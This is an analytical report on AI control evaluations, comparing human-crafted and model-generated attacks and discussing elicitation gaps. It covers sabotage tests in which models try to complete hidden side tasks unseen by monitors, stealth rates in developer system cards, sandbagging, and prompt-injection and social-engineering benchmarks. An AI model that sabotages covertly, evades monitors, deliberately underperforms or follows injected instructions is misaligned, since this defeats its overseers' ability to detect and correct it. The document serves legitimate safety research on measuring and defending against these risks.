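# Human-crafted and model-generated attacks in AI control experiments, and what the gap says about elicitation

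## What counts as a human-crafted or a model-generated attack?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to use AI models safely even if the models work against the people who run them. Its basic experiment, the control evaluation, tests whether safeguards prevent harm on the assumption that the model is trying to cause it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that no one can yet guarantee that highly capable systems will act as people intend. A red team of people, models or both therefore plays the attacker. If the red team attacks badly, the safeguards look better than they are, because testers record a failed attack whether a safeguard stopped a capable attempt or a clumsy one would have failed anyway.

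CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, compares red-teaming to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. Suppose the bank mainly fears someone persuading an employee to open the door, but gives its testers lockpicks instead of personnel files. The testers may well fail, and the bank will then overestimate its security. The essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* similarly requires that the stand-in attacker be at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. For human adversaries, testers can check this roughly by comparing labor and skill. The essay gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. Testers can't make this comparison for a model, so they have to estimate what it could do if it tried.

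Testers can estimate the danger using attacks that people devise or attacks that the model devises itself. Where the model's attacks do worse, the model may be unable to attack as well as people can, or the testers may have failed to draw out its ability. If the model is the weaker attacker, safeguards that hold against people's attacks probably have some margin against the model. If it can attack better than it did in testing, a test that relies on the model's own attacks understates the danger, and even people's attacks may fall short of what the model could manage.

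### The three jobs of an attack

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as an organized search, by people assigned to the job, for a system's weak points and ways to misuse it. The definition does not specify who devises an attack or who performs it. Any attack involves choosing a goal, planning how to achieve it, and carrying out the plan, and a person or a model can do each of these.

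| Job | If a person does it | If a model does it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A researcher decides that the attack should expose a private file | A model proposes possible harms and picks one to attempt |
| Devising the plan | A red-teamer works out the steps or writes the deceptive text | A model works out its own way to the goal |
| Carrying it out | The red-teamer sends the messages or makes the changes | A model takes the steps, using tools and reacting to what happens |

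That makes eight combinations, not counting cases in which a person and a model share a job. Purely human and purely model-made attacks are only two of the eight, and most published "human" attacks are mixtures. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives a control example in which a red team prompts a model to execute attacks it considers promising, so people choose the approach and the model carries it out. In *SEA*, a benchmark of social-engineering attacks on AI agents, He, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise wrote the goals and plans themselves and had a model conduct the conversations.

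People usually contribute to model-generated attacks too, most often by setting the goal. CSET (2024), reporting from the hacker conference DEF CON, observed that software for automating red-teaming cannot help its users decide which kinds of flaws to test for. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more autonomous system, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. These are pieces of text that an attacker plants, in material an AI agent reads, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. GPT-Red devises its attacks without human help, but people still set its objective for each scenario. It must also put its text in a fixed place, and automatic checks reject attacks that a realistic adversary could not have made.

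Researchers are aware that red-teaming can mix human and model work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the best current red-teaming as a combination of automated and manual attacks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares major red-teaming datasets, with separate marks for human work, AI work and collaboration between the two. But the label "collaboration" alone doesn't show who did which job, which readers need to know to compare attackers.

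This report classifies attacks by who planned them. An attack is human-crafted if a person wrote the plan, regardless of who carries it out, and model-generated if a model wrote the plan, regardless of who set the goal. Planning is the natural basis for the distinction because, in both kinds of attack, people often set the goal and a model often carries out the plan.

Some attacks still don't fit neatly into either category. If a prompt tells a model to think carefully before acting, the planning is left to the model, but if it lists five tactics likely to work, whoever wrote the prompt has already done part of the planning. A person who reads fifty plans from a model and keeps the best one has contributed judgment but written none of the plan. It is best to describe such attacks by saying who did each part of the work, since either label alone would hide someone's contribution.

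### Separating planning from execution

A plan can be good and still fail because the attacker bungles it. It helps to split the chance of success into two factors:

chance of success = chance that the plan is sound × chance of carrying it out, given a sound plan

A plan is "sound" here if it would reach its goal despite the safeguards, provided the attacker made no mistakes. The formula assumes that unsound plans never succeed. If some succeed by luck, the formula needs another term to account for them.

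Suppose, for illustration, that a human red-teamer produces a sound plan 90% of the time and a model carries out a sound plan 30% of the time. The human-crafted attack then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the model instead writes its own plans, 40% of which are sound, and carries out the sound ones with the same 30% reliability, the model-generated attack succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

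The human-crafted attack does 2.25 times as well, which is the ratio of the planning factors, 0.9 to 0.4. The execution factor cancels because the model carries out both attacks. The comparison therefore isolates planning and doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than a person at execution. The human-crafted attack still scores only 0.27, mainly because the model executed the plan poorly, so the low score doesn't mean that the person planned badly.

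Measuring the effect of execution requires holding the plan fixed and changing who carries it out. If a person could carry out a sound plan 80% of the time, human plans carried out by humans would succeed at a rate of 0.72, six times the model's 0.12. In this example, planning accounts for a factor of 2.25 and execution for a factor of about 2.7, but readers couldn't separate the two if a study reported only the overall success rates.

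It also matters whether a study reports the gap as a ratio or a difference. If better tools doubled the model's execution rate to 0.6, the two original scores would rise to 0.54 and 0.24. The ratio would stay at 2.25, but the difference would grow from 15 percentage points to 30, even though the planning had not changed. Gaps in percentage points are therefore hard to compare between experiments whose models differ in how reliably they execute plans.

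The cancellation assumes that the model executes its own plans and other people's equally well, which may well be false. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that models may do much worse by imitating human strategies than by following strategies that suit their own strengths. Its example is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. If the model in the invented example carried out its own sound plans half the time, its score would rise to 0.20, and the gap between 0.27 and 0.20 would hide most of the difference in planning. The total scores don't show this, so someone has to read the records of failed runs to see whether the plan or the execution was at fault.

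The division between devising an attack and carrying it out also varies between experiments. A plan can be a single line, which leaves nearly all the work to whoever carries it out, or it can specify every word. In the set-up that Wallace and colleagues describe, the attacking model submits finished text and the test software inserts it at a preset point, so the result depends almost entirely on how well the model devised the text. Many control evaluations instead require a model to complete a long task while successfully pursuing a hidden goal, so a model that writes excellent injections could still fail partway through.

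### Attack success rate and query budget

Experimenters estimate the chance of success with an attack success rate, usually a percentage. CSET defines it as the proportion of tests that the AI system under attack failed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading. They point out that most studies report the share of attack goals that the attacker met, and that studies differ in how they turn several tries at one goal into a single verdict. If an attacker makes ten tries at one goal and succeeds once, the rate is 10% when counted by tries, but 100% when counted by goals if one success is enough.

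In their experiment on how attackers use repeated tries, Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as a success if at least one attack in it works. That count may suit a developer who fears a single catastrophic leak, while a developer who wants to know how reliable an attacker is will care about the share of attempts that succeed. Comparing one kind of figure with the other, however, produces a gap that comes from the counting method, not from whether people or models wrote the attacks.

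The query budget is the number of tries an attacker may make against the target before the attack is scored. GPT-Red can send a draft to the model it is attacking, study the response, revise the draft and send it again, and during training only the final version earns a reward. Of the two factors, this practice improves the plan, because the attacker learns what the target does and discards ideas that fail. Repeated scored attempts, by contrast, can raise the success rate per goal even if the attacker learns nothing between them, because each is another chance to succeed by luck.

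### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, search or further training to bring out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompts that encourage strategic thinking, access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Another technique is to put the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it try something, look at the outcome and try again, instead of answering only once.

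AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Those figures are for model performance in general, not attacks on safeguards, but they show that it is risky to treat a poor result from a bare prompt as the model's limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, draws the strict conclusion that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test configuration unless it explains how the model was elicited.

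The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could reach with better elicitation. In the earlier example, the model's own plans were sound 40% of the time. If that figure came from a single plain prompt, and it rises to 70% when the model can draft several plans and criticize them, the overall success rate goes from 0.12 to 0.21. The human-crafted attack still succeeds more often, at 0.27, but 9 of the original 15 percentage points were an elicitation gap. The remaining 6 may reflect a lack of ability, or they may shrink with a better method. Since nobody observes a model's best possible performance, experiments can put a lower bound on the elicitation gap but cannot easily show that it is zero.

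Looking at why the model failed is more useful than guessing. METR (2024), which evaluates the abilities of AI models, proposed sorting failures by how easily further elicitation would fix them. "Spurious" failures have little to do with underlying ability, as when software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its budget left. METR advises evaluators to fix these, or even to count the affected runs as successes. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out.

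Applied to attacks, METR's scheme separates a model that declined to write a plan from one that wrote a flawed plan. Only the flawed plan is evidence of weak planning, and it is not conclusive. METR counts some failures as "real" even though a better scaffold might fix them, if that scaffold would take a lot of labor to build. It also describes the whole scheme as informed guesswork that it had not tested experimentally. Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, makes the sorting harder because a deliberate flaw can look like an honest mistake.

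A little training may remove a refusal or teach a model the format of its tools, which is elicitation in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs, and it is hard to say how much of the resulting skill the model already had. The distinction between eliciting skill and adding it may not matter much to an evaluator who wants to know what attackers could make of a stolen model, but it does matter to someone asking what a deployed model could do without further training. METR's guidelines take a middle position, aiming at abilities within reach of "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement."

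Evaluators also need to decide when to stop elicitation. In its evaluation protocol, METR (2024) suggested asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. If the human plans came from specialists who had weeks to practice and the model's plans came from one prompt, the answer is very likely yes, and the gap between them is still weak evidence of what the model can do.

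## What have control experiments and sabotage tests reported?

Most published control experiments aim to compare safeguards, and they divide the planning of attacks between people and models differently. In the 2023 experiments on backdoored programming solutions, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, chose the attack strategy and GPT-4 wrote the code with the hidden flaws. The researchers' safeguards were substantially better than simple alternatives at keeping that code out. In the 2025 experiments on multi-step command-line tasks, researchers again designed the strategy for a model to carry out, and the best safeguards stopped most attacks while reducing usefulness only slightly. For SHADE-Arena (2025), a benchmark of covert sabotage, researchers chose the harmful goals but left planning and execution to the models, which usually failed or got caught. In the 2026 workshop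 paper *Better Attacks for Better Monitors*, people supplied the seed plans and AI agents developed them into finished attacks. A leading monitor's safety score was 27 percentage points lower against these attacks than against attacks elicited from models.

The programming and command-line experiments used human-crafted attacks, and SHADE-Arena used model-generated ones. Their tasks, models and safeguards also differ, so subtracting one set of results from the other wouldn't measure a gap in planning. AI developers have since run SHADE-Arena on one model after another, and those results look like a better basis for comparison.

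### SHADE-Arena scores in Anthropic's system cards

A system card describes how a developer tested a new model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes sabotage tests such as SHADE-Arena in its cards. Each SHADE-Arena task pairs a long piece of ordinary work with a harmful side task. Anthropic instructs the model to finish both without being detected by a monitor, a second AI model that rates how suspicious the record of the run looks. The attack succeeds if the model completes the side task and the monitor's rating stays below a threshold, and Anthropic calls the share of runs that succeed the stealth rate.

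Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reports a stealth rate of 18% when the monitor could read the model's reasoning. In April, Anthropic reported roughly 4–5% for Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reported 4–5% in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 16–17% in September. Anthropic changed the test as well as the model over this period, so the drop of about three quarters and the later rise don't necessarily reflect changes in the ability to sabotage.

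| Card (2026) | Monitor | Attacker's instructions | Stealth rate with reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Claude Sonnet 4 | Revised since the Opus 4.5 card | Opus 4.6: 18% |
| Mythos Preview, April | Based on Opus 4.6; reasons before scoring | No change reported | Mythos Preview: 4–5%; Opus 4.6: 0–3% |
| Opus 5, July | Not named | No change reported | Opus 5: 4–5%; Mythos Preview: "well below" which Opus 5 fell |
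| Mythos 5.1, September | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of the standard instructions and others found by automated search | Mythos 5.1 and Mythos Preview: 16–17% |

Opus 4.6's stealth rate dropped from 18% in the February results to between 0 and 3% in the April results, depending on how much reasoning Anthropic allowed it. Anthropic lists the new monitor as the only change since its card for another model, Sonnet 4.6, so the monitor probably accounts for most of the drop. A stealth rate measures an attacker against a particular monitor, so an attacker of constant skill will look weaker whenever the developer improves the monitor. Against the April monitor, Mythos Preview did somewhat better than Opus 4.6, although its headline figure of 4–5% is lower than the 18% Opus 4.6 scored in February.

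The July results have a similar problem. Anthropic describes Opus 5's 4–5% as well below Mythos Preview's score, yet Mythos Preview's own card also reported 4–5%. Mythos Preview must have scored considerably higher when Anthropic tested it alongside Opus 5, so the two models differ even though their headline figures match. Anthropic doesn't explain why Mythos Preview's score changed.

The scores also rest on few tasks. In July and September Anthropic averaged over 24 tasks with equal weight, so a model that always succeeded at one task and never at the others would score about 4.2%, and one that always succeeded at four would score 16.7%. A rise from 4% to 17% could therefore mean that a model has become generally better at sabotage, or that it now succeeds at three more tasks. Anthropic notes that the successes in July clustered in a small number of tasks. Its error bars reflect variation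 between attempts at the same tasks, but not how the score might differ on another 24 tasks.

### Completing the sabotage and hiding it

Anthropic also uses LinuxArena, a benchmark from Redwood Research and the company EquiStamp in which the model operates a real Linux machine. In July, Anthropic reported a stealth rate below 1% for Opus 5. In September, it reported about 22% for Mythos 5.1 without extended thinking, a mode that gives the model more room to reason, and 13% with it. As with SHADE-Arena, both the monitor and the attacker's instructions had changed between the two reports, so the difference between the two models' rates doesn't measure how much better Mythos 5.1 is.

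These results do allow a rough separation of two skills:

stealth rate = chance of completing the side task × chance of escaping notice, given completion

Without extended thinking, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half of its attempts. If that figure and the 22% describe the same runs, the monitor missed about 0.22 / 0.5 = 44% of the completed attacks. Opus 5 completed the side task more often than other recent Opus models, but the monitor caught nearly all of those attempts. Its score of under 1% is therefore a poor measure of its ability to complete the task. In April, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview completed 69 of roughly 200 side tasks on Minimal-LinuxBench, an early adaptation of the same benchmark, counting completions whether or not the monitor noticed them.

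That helps in deciding how far to rely on a monitor, but it is less useful for comparing human and model planning because it doesn't show whether the monitor caught an attack because of its plan or its execution.

### What Anthropic says about its elicitation

In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation, which means its tests might understate what its models can do. It later found Opus 4.6 "clearly under-elicited" on the Subversion Strategy evaluation, which measures whether a model can limit harmful actions to rare occasions that testers are likely to miss. The problem was bad enough to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the results, and it had no replacement test ready. Anthropic did not extend that judgment to SHADE-Arena.

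On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6's stealth rate rose to 46% when it had a private scratchpad that the monitor couldn't read. Anthropic treated this as an approximate upper bound on what the model could achieve with maximal elicitation. The figure helps show how much the monitor gained from seeing the model's reasoning. It is weaker as an upper bound because the model still had to come up with its own plan, and a person might have supplied a better one. A different monitor would also have produced a different figure.

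Anthropic also compared models to judge risk. Without extended thinking, the setting in which earlier models had done best, Opus 4.6 had a stealth rate of 16%, against 26% for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore concluded that the risk of successful sabotage had not increased. This reasoning works if the instructions brought out both models' abilities about equally well, which later evidence from LinuxArena makes doubtful. When Anthropic ran an automated search for better attacker instructions in September, the gains were largest for Mythos 5.1 and smallest for Opus 4.8, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near zero whatever instructions it received. An older model could therefore look stronger than a newer one only because the standard instructions suit it better.

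### Was 4–5% really Mythos Preview's limit?

In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's 4–5% stealth rate was close to its "prompt-elicited ceiling," the best it could do without further training. It had two main reasons. First, Mythos Preview refused some side tasks more often than other models, but instructions that reduced these refusals didn't raise its stealth rate, and no model had succeeded undetected on those tasks. Second, a version of the model without training to avoid harm did slightly worse than the released version.

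Both reasons concern refusal, which METR's scheme for sorting failures would class as a "spurious" cause of a low score. Anthropic had checked for it and found that it made little difference. A willing model could still have attacked badly because its instructions were poor. Anthropic did try to improve them. On SHADE-Arena, hand-written instructions made Mythos Preview more likely to succeed when it attacked but less likely to attack at all. They didn't carry over well to Minimal-LinuxBench, where its success rate per attempt fell.

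Five months later, Mythos Preview scored 16–17% on SHADE-Arena, nearly four times its supposed ceiling of 4–5%. The automated search for instructions, which Anthropic introduced for the September card, may explain the rise, but Anthropic had also changed the monitor from Opus 4.6 in April to the newer Opus 4.8. If the new monitor was better, the search must have added more than the difference between the scores. Some of the rise would instead be due to the monitor if Opus 4.8 was more lenient in practice. The July results make the rise harder to attribute to the search, since Mythos Preview was already scoring well above 4–5% then and Anthropic mentions no automated search in that card.

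LinuxArena gives firmer evidence that the instructions matter. Anthropic compared the standard instructions with the ones its search had found, using the same monitor and models. The instructions from the search markedly raised the stealth rate of every model tested except Sonnet 5, and Anthropic concluded that the search accounted for much of the September results. Models that had appeared almost incapable of covert sabotage under the standard instructions could therefore do noticeably better without new training, which is an elicitation gap in the sense used here.

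The improved figures may not be typical of the models either. Anthropic ran each model with every set of instructions and reported the highest score, which can reflect luck as well as better instructions. It also tuned the instructions to the same benchmark it used for scoring, and the April experience suggests that instructions tuned to one benchmark may do little on another. A developer looking for the worst case has good reason to test this way. Even with this approach, a large majority of attempts in every LinuxArena setting failed or were caught.

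These results don't show how high the rates could go. Anthropic had not tried fine-tuning Mythos Preview for sabotage, and it acknowledged that fine-tuning would be needed to reveal substantially higher ability, if the model had it. Because a model might be underperforming deliberately, Anthropic gave this omission as one reason for having only moderate confidence in its conclusions. It also said that its evaluations didn't closely match the tasks it was worried about. The only limitation I would add is that the model had to devise most of the attack itself in all these tests.

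### The comparison that is missing

Neither the control experiments nor the system cards report a comparison that would show how much human planning adds. Researchers would need to give people and a model the same side tasks, time, tools and number of practice attempts against the same monitor, then have one model carry out both sets of plans. Anthropic's hand-written instructions from April and its machine-found instructions from September come from different tests with different monitors. They also had different purposes, since the April instructions were meant to make the model choose its opportunities and the September ones were meant to maximize its overall stealth rate.

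The 27-point difference in *Better Attacks for Better Monitors* is the closest to a direct comparison of human-seeded and model-elicited attacks. But AI agents also repeatedly refined the human-seeded attacks. Unless the model's own plans were refined as thoroughly, some of the 27 points may come from the extra refinement rather than the human-written plans.

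## Who does better when people and models attack the same targets?

Researchers have directly compared how well people and models attack AI systems from the outside, using prompt injection or social engineering, such as posing as someone the agent's user trusts. Control evaluations address a different threat, that the agent itself might deliberately sabotage its operators' work. Each study below compares human and automated attacks on the same targets, which the published control experiments have not done. The four studies' results apply only loosely to sabotage, because prompt injection tests the ability to plan far more than the ability to carry out a long, covert task.

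### Where people did better

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The researchers got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. They used several automated attacks and an online competition with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000.

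Part of the work used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with software tools while an attacker tries to divert it. Each scenario combines a task, a goal for the attacker, a target model and usually a defense. People and an automated search both attacked 29 of these scenarios. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed injections, received the target's responses and proposed new injections, for up to 800 queries per scenario. These attacks are model-generated because the model wrote the text, although the researchers designed the search and edited the model's instructions.

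At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%). But the human result combines many people's attempts, and the search ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues therefore also compared the search with the only three participants who had tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two. Three people are too few to represent skilled attackers in general, and anyone who attempts all 29 is probably more persistent than most. Still, the search seems to have performed about as well as a dedicated individual and clearly worse than all the participants combined.

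People and the search worked under different conditions, not all of which favored the same side. The search had no restarts. Its results varied a lot from run to run, so Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would raise its score significantly. People didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. When the target had an injection-detection filter, the search received the filter's confidence score as feedback.

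The competition's rules also drew people's effort away from the goal the researchers later used for their main results. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, and an attack succeeded only if the agent could still finish the user's task. Nasr and colleagues dropped that requirement when they counted people's successes, to match how they had run the search. People also spread their effort unevenly over the scenarios, which makes the individual scores hard to interpret.

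The search's 69% also depends on the choice of targets. In a wider set of AgentDojo runs without defenses, the search succeeded in 100% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against GPT-5 Mini. When GPT-5 Mini had a defense that marks off trusted text, the rate fell to 47%. The search would probably have scored higher on a set of scenarios with fewer GPT-5 models. The crowd's score was already at the maximum, so we can't tell from these scenarios how far ahead of the search the crowd really was.

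Human authorship alone didn't make an attack strong. Nasr and colleagues also tried a fixed attack template that comes with AgentDojo, and it succeeded on none of the competition's scenarios. The participants and the search could both change their text after a failure, but the template stayed the same.

SEA, the social-engineering benchmark by He and colleagues, produced a wider gap in people's favor. Each of its 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, gives the attacker a false identity, some knowledge of the victim and a human-written plan for a conversation with the victim's AI agent. The attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorized payment or leaks sensitive information. The researchers also had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-8B write plans. When the victim's agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the human plans succeeded in 84.3% of cases. GPT-5.4's plans, the most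 successful of the model-written ones, succeeded in 31.3%.

GPT-5.4 played the attacker throughout the benchmark, so its skill at execution should largely cancel out of the ratio of about 2.7 between the two rates. None of the other three studies separates planning from execution as cleanly. The 53-percentage-point gap is also much larger than the noise. When He and colleagues repeated a sample of their experiments three times, the standard deviation of the success rates averaged about 7 points.

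The human planners had far more information than the models, though. The human team spent about an hour on each task, drew on documented fraud cases and worked with anti-fraud specialists. Its members also had the fictional victim's full profile, including family members and bank accounts, and a list of seven design rules. The models received only a domain, such as payments or travel, and a difficulty level.

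The faults that He and colleagues found in the model-written plans are partly due to what the model wasn't given. Some plans included details about the victim that didn't exist, which a planner that had never seen the profile could hardly avoid. Others included requests for implausibly large sums, which looks more like poor judgment, but the human team had a rule that every sum must correspond to a realistic cost. A model with the same profile and rule might have made neither mistake.

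The same doubt applies to the results by difficulty level. At the higher levels, the attacker knows more about the victim, and the agent can no longer check the attacker's story with anyone reliable. The human plans used these advantages, and their success rate rose from 72.5% at the lowest level to 94.9% at the highest. The model-written plans stayed between 12% and 35% with no clear trend. He and colleagues conclude that models fail to exploit the attacker's stronger position, but a planner without the victim's details has little to exploit.

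Indirect evidence suggests that GPT-5.4 could plan better than this. He and colleagues also let it revise its attacks based on earlier successes and failures, and trained Qwen3-8B to resist the revised attacks. After the training, the success rate of the human-written plans against Qwen3-8B fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. The revised attacks must have been similar enough to the human-written plans to help the model resist those too, although the training may also have made it more cautious in general. He and colleagues did not report how often the revised plans would have worked against the original Qwen3-8B, which we would need to know to compare the planners.

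The choice of target also widened the gap. Qwen3-8B was the easiest to deceive of the 11 models tested on the Chinese tasks. The same human plans succeeded 18.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 16.9% against GPT-6, so the gap could not have reached 53 points against either model, even if the model-written plans had never worked. The human advantage in financial damage was uneven even against Qwen3-8B. Human plans cost the victim an average of 237 to 6,623 yuan per task, depending on the level, while model-written plans cost less than 280 yuan at every level.

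He et al. take the comparison as proof that human design is essential. I think it supports the narrower claim that an hour of well-informed human work produces a much better plan than a model that knows almost nothing about the victim.

### Where automated attackers did better

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, April 2025) found that people solved hacking challenges more often when they used automation, although it doesn't quite compare people with models. The study analyzed logs from Crucible, a public platform on which the company Dreadnode sets the challenges. Over 400 days from February 2024, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges involving language models. Typically, the user had to get a chatbot to give away a secret. The study counted all of a user's attempts at one challenge as a single case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5%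 of the cases in which they used automation and 47.6% of the rest.

"Automated" here means that a program sent the attempts. Users could type into a chat window or connect their own code. An attack was still human-crafted if a user thought of the approach and had a script try hundreds of variations on it. Some scripts adjusted their attempts to the chatbot's responses, and a model may have written the text of some attempts, but the figures don't separate these cases. Of the 347 automated pairs, 187 also involved some work by hand. Their success rate was 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for the 160 that relied on automation alone.

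Users chose their own method, so it is hard to attribute any of the gap to automation. Someone who writes a script for a hacking challenge probably has more skill and patience than someone who types a few messages and leaves. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions.

The way Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions added to the contrast. They first labeled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual and any session of more than 1,000 as automated, so a visitor who gave up after three messages would usually lower the manual success rate. For less obvious sessions, they used a trained classifier and two language models as judges. The judges' counts differed widely, with Claude 3.7 identifying 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o identifying 881.

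Mulla and colleagues acknowledge another kind of selection: people seldom automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes. This helps explain why successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6. Automation also did worse on some individual challenges. On the challenge with the most users, 33% of manual users succeeded, compared with 27% of those who used automation. But only about 2% of that challenge's users automated anything, so the automated success rate is based on a handful of people.

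OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model that plans its own attacks, succeeded on 84% of scenarios in a prompt injection test, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI reported these results in July 2026, in the announcement accompanying the paper by Wallace and colleagues. The test was an internal copy of a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original competition, which the company Gray Swan AI organized with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks in late 2025, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The agent used tools such as shopping or home automation services in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots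 in 8. The organizers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't favor one developer's models.

An attacker in the arena filled one slot in something the agent was about to read, such as an email or a web page. Attackers could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to make the agent take, but the agent had only one turn to take it. Dziemian and colleagues consider this setup more generous to attackers than real conditions, where an attacker would first have to find out what the agent was doing.

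Attacks in the arena also had to meet a stricter standard. In most scenarios, the agent had to both take the harmful action and give the user a final reply that showed no sign of anything wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. The reply requirement makes the arena a little more like a control evaluation, although a monitor in a control evaluation usually examines the agent's actions as well as its reply.

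For the internal copy, Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. GPT-Red had trained heavily for this on other scenarios, and it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting a final attack. An ordinary GPT-5.5 without that access did only about as well as people.

Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general. People may, for example, find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red hasn't found. People got no credit in the arena for finding new scenarios, because its organizers had already chosen the scenario, the harmful action and the place for the attacker's text.

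GPT-Red's lead was also shown against only one target. Against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in the same setting. OpenAI also replayed human attacks from the arena against GPT-5.6, and none worked, though the automatic grading wrongly counted one as a success. Participants had written those attacks against older models, so the replay doesn't show how well people would do if they could study GPT-5.6 themselves.

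### What does the 13% measure?

Taken literally, success on 13% of scenarios would mean that hundreds of participants together broke about 5 of the 41 scenarios against GPT-5.1. That is hard to reconcile with the results from Nasr and colleagues, whose recruited crowd broke all 29 scenarios in their comparison, including some with GPT-5 as the target.

Figures from the arena support the same conclusion. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a benchmark of 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition, with an average of seven and a maximum of nine per combination of model and scenario. That implies about 380 combinations with at least one success, out of at most 533 (13 models times 41 scenarios). As a group, participants broke roughly 70% of the combinations. GPT-5.1 would have to be much harder to break than the average model for participants to have succeeded on only 13% of its scenarios.

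In their paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the results as average attack success rates, which suggests a likelier reading. If GPT-Red submitted one final attack per scenario, its average success rate equals the share of scenarios it broke. People submitted many attacks per scenario, so their average can be far lower than the share of scenarios that somebody broke.

It is less clear which human attacks OpenAI averaged. Participants in the arena could try an attack and look at the agent's response before they submitted anything for judging. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 of the attacks succeeded, which gives two different averages:

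success per attempt = 8,648 / 271,588 = 3.2%

success per submission = 8,648 / 67,634 = 12.8%

OpenAI's 13% can't be GPT-5.1's overall rate per attempt, because the highest such rate was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%. It matches the rate per submission, but that rate covers all 13 models and OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5.1 alone, so the match may be a coincidence. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain the calculation, which may also have averaged over only some of the scenarios.

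If the 13% counts submissions, the comparison is fairer in one respect, because both sides could test drafts before committing to one. It would still compare a heavily trained specialist with the average entry in an open contest, whose participants ranged from novices to a few experts who had a disproportionate share of the successes. Whichever average OpenAI used, a single attack by GPT-Red worked on GPT-5.1 far more often than one by a typical participant. The figures don't show that GPT-Red could break scenarios that the participants as a group could not.

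### The set-ups side by side

Nasr and colleagues could have reached the opposite result from the same attacks if they had scored people by the average submission, as OpenAI may have done. In Nasr's competition, between 0% and 43.7% of submissions succeeded against defended targets, depending on the model and the defense, so people would have scored below the search's 69%. If OpenAI had instead credited people with every scenario that any participant broke, the human score would probably have been much closer to GPT-Red's 84%.

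Preparation and effort varied as much as the scoring did. SEA's human planners had the victim's profile, while the models didn't. GPT-Red had been trained for the task, and automated sessions on Crucible contained about 60 times as many attempts as manual ones. The side with the advantage did better each time, and none of the researchers swapped the advantages to see whether the other side would then win.

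| Study | Target | Who planned | Who executed | Attacker's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Tool-using agents with various defenses, 29 scenarios | Competition participants, or Gemini 2.5 Pro inside a search | Software inserted the text | People: limited feedback, no word of any defense. Search: up to 800 queries per scenario, with the target's responses | At least one person succeeded on 100% of scenarios; the search on 69%; the best individual on 75% |
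| He and colleagues | Qwen3-8B acting as a personal agent | People with specialist advice, or a model | GPT-5.4 | Messages from outside only. Human planners knew the victim's profile; models knew only the domain and difficulty level | Human plans 84.3%; best model-written plans 31.3% |
| Mulla and colleagues | Language models in 30 hacking challenges | Mostly users, perhaps with help from models in some scripts | Users typing by hand, or their scripts | Repeated queries, by a method each user chose | Automated 69.5% of user-challenge pairs; manual 47.6% |
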